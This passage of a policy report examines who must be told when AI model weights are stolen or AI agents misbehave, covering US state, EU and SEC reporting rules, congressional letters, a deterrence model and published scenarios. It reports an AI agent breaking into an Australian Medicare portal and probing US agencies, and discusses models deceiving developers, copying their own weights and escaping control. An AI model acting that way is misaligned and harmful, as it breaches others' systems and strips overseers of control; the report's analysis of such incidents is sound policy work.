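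A company might therefore report that millions of its model's answers were stolen for distillation and still hide the theft of the model itself, so such a report is weak evidence that no model was stolen.

Public statements about attempts to steal the weights themselves have been much vaguer. On the day the agencies published their advisory, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers were "increasingly targeting AI assets", including proprietary models and source code, according to CNN. It listed model weights among the valuable targets for espionage and extortion. Reports like this can describe a trend without identifying any victim, and a company that has been robbed may not be willing to let others publish more than that.

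### The Australian health portal

In one accident, a different group went uninformed for a time, the government whose system was affected. In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its AI agents, programs that can act on computers by themselves, had broken into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later, depending on when in August it found out.

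A company in one country had harmed a government in another. Unless Australian officials had noticed the intrusion themselves, they could not check what the agent had seen or close the route it had used until OpenAI told them. Australia is an American ally, so such a delay could damage trust between the two governments even if the American government had nothing to do with it.

OpenAI notified Canberra confidentially, but the public learned of the break-in soon afterwards. Transluce, a non-profit research group, searches the internet for signs of AI agents misbehaving. After Transluce spotted the activity, OpenAI confirmed the Australian break-in and failed attempts on the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *واشنطن تخشى سرقة الصين نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركية*. Transluce later found what looked like clumsy attempts to break into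 Library and Archives Canada. Part of the evidence came from a Portuguese web archive, which had recorded 899 requests involving the library's search service. The researchers told the Canadian government, though they couldn't confirm that the agents were OpenAI's. Canada's cybersecurity agency said there was no indication of a breach of government systems.

Transluce's role resembles that of the Swedish nuclear plant that detected fallout from Chernobyl. An agent that tries to enter other people's computers leaves traces there that outsiders can find and publish, whereas a stolen model running on a rival's private machines may leave none. This kind of accident is therefore probably more likely to be exposed than a well-hidden theft. Publicity also reaches rival governments, which had no other certain way of knowing that the developer had lost control of its agents.

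Before the Medicare case, the companies had mostly reported their own agents' break-ins. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each done so and that regulators had caught none of the incidents. All three had used the same testing contractor, Irregular, whose test systems had stayed connected to the public internet, according to the same report. The contractor told reporters that this misconfiguration caused the Anthropic and Meta incidents, and that the models had not escaped a sealed environment. Companies may find it easier to admit an error in a test setup than the theft of a model, because they can fix the error but can't undo the theft.

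### What members of Congress asked

On 29 April 2026, Republican senators Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks wrote to the heads of nine AI companies. They asked whether each company could robustly protect its weights from Chinese attackers, how many people had access to the weights, and how many of those people were Chinese nationals. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes the text of the letter, which set a deadline of 26 May.

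The senators, including a committee chairman, also asked each firm about its policy on notifying the government if it detected or suspected that a foreign-linked actor had copied its weights. They asked firms without such a policy to explain why. They asked the same questions about cases in which a firm's own model tried to copy its weights out or otherwise acted against its operator's intentions in a way that threatened national security. None of the nine questions asked directly whether a theft had already happened.

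In letters dated 30 September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, requested information on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to get at the model weights of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper, who reported on the letters for Reuters, wrote that there were many reports of distillation but few known cases of weight theft. Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead at the push of a button if it stole an advanced model's weights. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

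Congress may have known about some attempts when Khanna sent the letters. His committee and the House Homeland Security Committee had been investigating Chinese AI models since April. Their joint November report has a classified annex and says that both committees received classified briefings. The investigation was mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models, so the briefings may not have covered attempts on American weights. Khanna may also have known of attempts that he could not mention and wanted the companies to describe them in a form he could use publicly. The letters show only that he considered what he had been told insufficient.

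Even a full and honest reply would cover only the attempts a company had noticed, so a legislator would also need to know how well the company could detect them.

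## Laws, proposals and scenarios on who must be told

The members of Congress had to ask because no federal law seems to require a developer to tell the US government directly that someone has copied its weights. A 2023 executive order came closest. According to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), it made developers of powerful models report who held the weights and how they protected the development process, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two American states, the European Union and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, have rules that could apply to a theft.

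| Rule | What a company must report | Does weight theft count without further harm? | Who is told | Deadline | Is the report public? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | No | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | No | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No |
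| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" | Probably not | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No |
| EU code of practice | The same, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Yes | The same | 5 days for a breach | No |
| SEC rule | Cyber incidents that matter to investors | Yes, if it is important enough to them | Everyone, through a public filing | 4 business days after the company judges it important | Yes |

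SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The RAISE Act was not yet in force in December 2026, because its effective date is 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU duties began in August 2025, and the SEC's in December 2023. In May 2025, banking associations asked the SEC to withdraw its rule. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

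### When a theft counts in California and New York

Under SB 53, copying a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell either state about the theft.

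The duty to report would arise only if the stolen copy later hurt someone and the developer found out. The developer might never find out if the thief ran the copy on private machines. Both laws also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it doesn't close the gap.

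Both laws count more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, including intangible property, as a catastrophe only if it results from a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A frontier model could be worth more than $1 billion, but a theft by human spies fits none of these categories. A theft by AI agents acting alone might qualify, as might a model copying its own weights to outside machines. Even then, the developer could argue that it had lost nothing because it still had the original. A fall in its share price would not count, because the RAISE Act excludes lost equity value and, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so does SB 53.

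New York first passed a broader definition. Under that bill, a theft of weights counted as a reportable incident even before it had hurt anyone, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that replaced this definition with California's.

Both laws are stricter about one kind of accident than about theft. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, the developer must report it when the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, even if nobody is hurt. So a developer may have to report an accident that no rival knows about, but need not report a theft by a rival. Reporting the accident need not weaken the country's bargaining position, because both states exempt such reports from their public records laws.

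Other accidents can go unreported because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's break-in at the Australian health portal, for example, would not have qualified on that ground. The laws also apply only in a limited way to a government's own AI programme, because both define catastrophic risk to exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

When a company must report, few people have to be told. California's officials may pass the report to the federal government, but must first strongly consider national security and trade secrets. New York's officials may pass it to other government bodies at their discretion. Neither law requires anyone to inform an ally. California will publish yearly summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028. The summaries will be anonymised and will omit details that would compromise national security. Because only a few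 companies train frontier models, even an anonymous entry could lead people to guess which company was involved.

The two laws restrict false denials more than silence. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow those procedures. A company whose model was stolen could therefore lawfully say nothing, but might break the law by claiming that its safeguards had worked. If companies obey this rule, a denial is some evidence that no theft took place.

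### Europe's five-day deadline

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Providers of these models must report serious incidents, which the Act defines by their results, such as a death, serious harm to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Secretly copying a model's file causes none of these results at first.

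The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. It names the exfiltration of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach and gives signatories five days to report such a breach. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. A company that has not signed could argue that the Act alone does not oblige it to report a theft that harmed nobody.

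The code could make it harder for the American government to hide a theft from allies in the EU. OpenAI, for instance, has promised to tell the European Commission's AI Office within days of learning that someone has taken its weights. If Washington ordered the company to stay silent, it would have to disobey either Washington or the AI Office. The public need not find out, because the Act obliges European officials to protect confidential information. Allies outside the EU, such as Britain and Japan, would not learn of the theft unless someone chose to tell them.

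This works much like the confidential notification that can be preferable in Farrell and Gibbons's model, except that the company gives the notice and cannot choose the recipient. The AI Office could warn other developers or demand tighter security, but it has no intelligence service to trace the copy.

The Act may not cover the most valuable models. It applies to models placed on the European market, and its recitals suggest that this generally excludes models used only for internal work that isn't essential to a product or service for others. Banerjee singled out models that speed up a developer's own research as especially worth stealing. SB 53 is broader in this respect because it applies as soon as a developer starts training a frontier model, but it excludes most thefts.

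The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European government would have no duty under the Act to tell the EU about an accident in a secret military AI programme.

### What investors must be told

The SEC's rule is the only one of the five that leads directly to publication. A listed company must file a public report within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The rule covers unauthorised copying by intruders or staff, even if nobody is hurt. It applies to companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, but not to privately held developers.

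A very large company might decide that the theft of one model was not material, because the cost of training a model is small compared with, for example, Alphabet's profits. But the SEC also expects companies to consider harm to their reputation and competitive position, so it would be hard to treat a rival state's theft of a company's best model as immaterial.

The attorney general can delay a filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances a further 60 for national security reasons. To delay beyond 120 days, the company would need special permission from the SEC. During the delay, the American government can lawfully know about the theft while investors, the public and allies do not.

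A filing could reveal how the victim detected the theft, even when the thief is a rival state. The Justice Department's guidelines accept as one ground for delay that a filing might expose a confidential source, which would include a spy in the thief's laboratory. But embarrassment before allies is not a ground, so a government with no operation or source to protect would have a weak case for delay.

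Some companies disclose state-backed intrusions quickly. On 12 January 2024, Microsoft discovered Russian state hackers in its employees' email. It announced this a week later, although it said the intrusion had not materially affected its operations. In March it added that the hackers had since accessed some of its source code. Microsoft could show that it was expelling the intruders and warning customers whose secrets had been in the emails. A developer whose model weights had been stolen would have less to offer its customers.

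### Proposals to widen the duty to report

A California state report published in November, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommended broadening incident reporting and cutting SB 53's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations have no force unless legislators adopt them. A shorter deadline would make no difference to a theft that injured nobody, because the developer would have no duty to report it unless California also dropped the injury condition.

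In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues also want California to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. They describe the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy. If so, its evidence about thefts will be misleading, because a yearly summary that lists none could mean that no model was stolen, or only that no stolen model was known to have hurt anyone.

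Two other recommendations would give more people a chance to reveal a theft. First, the state would license independent auditors and require them to give regulators unredacted findings. California's existing laws set standards for auditors but do not require developers to hire them (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Second, the state would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The first hint of a theft may come from a former employee, as it did with OpenAI's 2023 breach.

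Congress could block these changes. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Under her version, California could still require companies to report every theft of weights.

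### How a threat to punish thieves affects secrecy

Besides deciding who must be told about a theft, a government has to decide how to respond to the thief. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, proposes that the United States commit in advance to consequences, such as sanctions, for stealing model weights. A detailed, largely classified framework would guide officials, while a shorter, less specific public statement would warn other states. The agenda argues that without a declared policy, the United States may retaliate anyway and bear the risks of doing so without having deterred the theft.

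Other states can judge whether a threat to punish theft is serious only from the thefts they hear about. They never see a thief punished if the victim hides every theft, and they learn that the threat was empty if the victim announces a theft and does nothing.

Suppose there are two kinds of government. One punishes every theft it detects, and the other never punishes any. The thief and other states initially think there is a 0.6 chance that the victim is the punishing kind, and a 0.5 chance that it detects any given theft. After a theft that brings no punishment, the thief must consider that the victim may simply have missed it. Its estimate that the victim is the punishing kind becomes

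(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.43.

| What the victim does after detecting a theft | Thief's estimate that the victim punishes | Other states' estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hides it and does not punish | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Hides it and punishes privately | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Announces it and does not punish | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Announces it and punishes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A victim that doesn't intend to punish the thief does better by hiding the theft. A public threat can therefore create a new motive for concealment. A president who has promised consequences, but needs the thief's help with a trade deal, would want to hide a theft that called for keeping the promise. Concealment protects the threat's credibility for a while, but not if the thefts continue. After three unpunished thefts, the thief's estimate of that credibility would fall to about 0.16.

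Other states may also suspect that the victim announces only the thefts it is willing to punish. If so, they will be less impressed by its public record, especially if they think many thefts have gone unannounced.

Punishing the thief privately avoids some of this. The agenda notes that the US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but has more trouble proving it in public. Officials could act on their private judgement under the classified framework, and the thief would know why. But, like secret sanctions, private punishment would not deter other potential thieves.

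A government could instead make a public example of a thief that failed. Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the United States treat even an attempted theft of weights as a threat to national security and respond accordingly. A foiled attempt is much less embarrassing to announce than a successful one, and punishing it would show other states that the threat of a response was real. But the announcement might help the next thief avoid the same defences.

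Even the public part of the policy is risky, according to the agenda, because a government that declares AI models to be strategic assets might advertise both their value and their vulnerability. The risk would be greater if a government announced that a model had already been stolen.

### Three imagined thefts

Writers on AI have described what such a theft might look like. Their scenarios are illustrations, so they show who the writers expected to be involved but not what governments would do.

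*AI Emergency Preparedness* describes a scenario in which an American developer builds a system that can plan and run experiments at superhuman speed, then pauses work on it until better safeguards are in place. American intelligence sees signs that foreign states know about the system and may try to steal it. A foreign actor then steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones, which risks either a loss of control or advanced attacks on other countries.

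Wasil and colleagues concentrate on detecting the plot before the theft, because a government has few options afterwards. Their scenario does not say whether anyone tells allies or the public. Most of the paper's remedies, such as hotlines, embedded auditors and regular interviews with staff, would give the American government information from the company. But the paper also says that containing the danger might require everyone holding the weights to coordinate, and it calls for ways to warn other countries quickly in an emergency. If a stolen model might escape the thief's control, other countries could use a warning, and the victim would have less reason to hide the theft.

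*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a fictional forecast in which China steals the weights of an American company's model, Agent-2, in early 2027. A monitoring system detects the unusual transfer. The theft bears unmistakable signs of a state operation, and the company's leaders tell the White House. The president orders retaliatory cyberattacks on China's leading AI company, but they do little damage because China has hardened its defences.

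The victim detects the theft, judges who did it and punishes it, all within a small circle of people. The story does not describe allies or voters learning of the theft, and America's allies know little about its most advanced models at that stage. The damaging leak comes months later, when a whistleblower reveals that a newer American model appears to be working against its makers. The public is alarmed, and allied governments are angry at how much the United States has kept from them. In this report's terms, the leaked secret is closer to an internal accident than to a theft. It is plausible that it would leak, since many employees could see the model's behaviour and had reason to fear it.

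*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Rivals would first have to spy on the project to learn how far it had advanced. The strategy thus assumes that a large AI project can't stay secret from other great powers, and that their ability to see into it helps to deter a dangerous race. The paper still calls for tight security around model weights, largely to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors.

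In this strategy, the rival learns about the project through its spies, and the state being watched is expected to assume this. Neither government has to tell the public for the strategy to work. If the argument is right, a government might sometimes be better off leaving a known spy in place, because a rival that can no longer see the project may fear the worst and attack it. Tolerating someone who is copying the weights would make little sense, because they would take the model itself and not just information about it.
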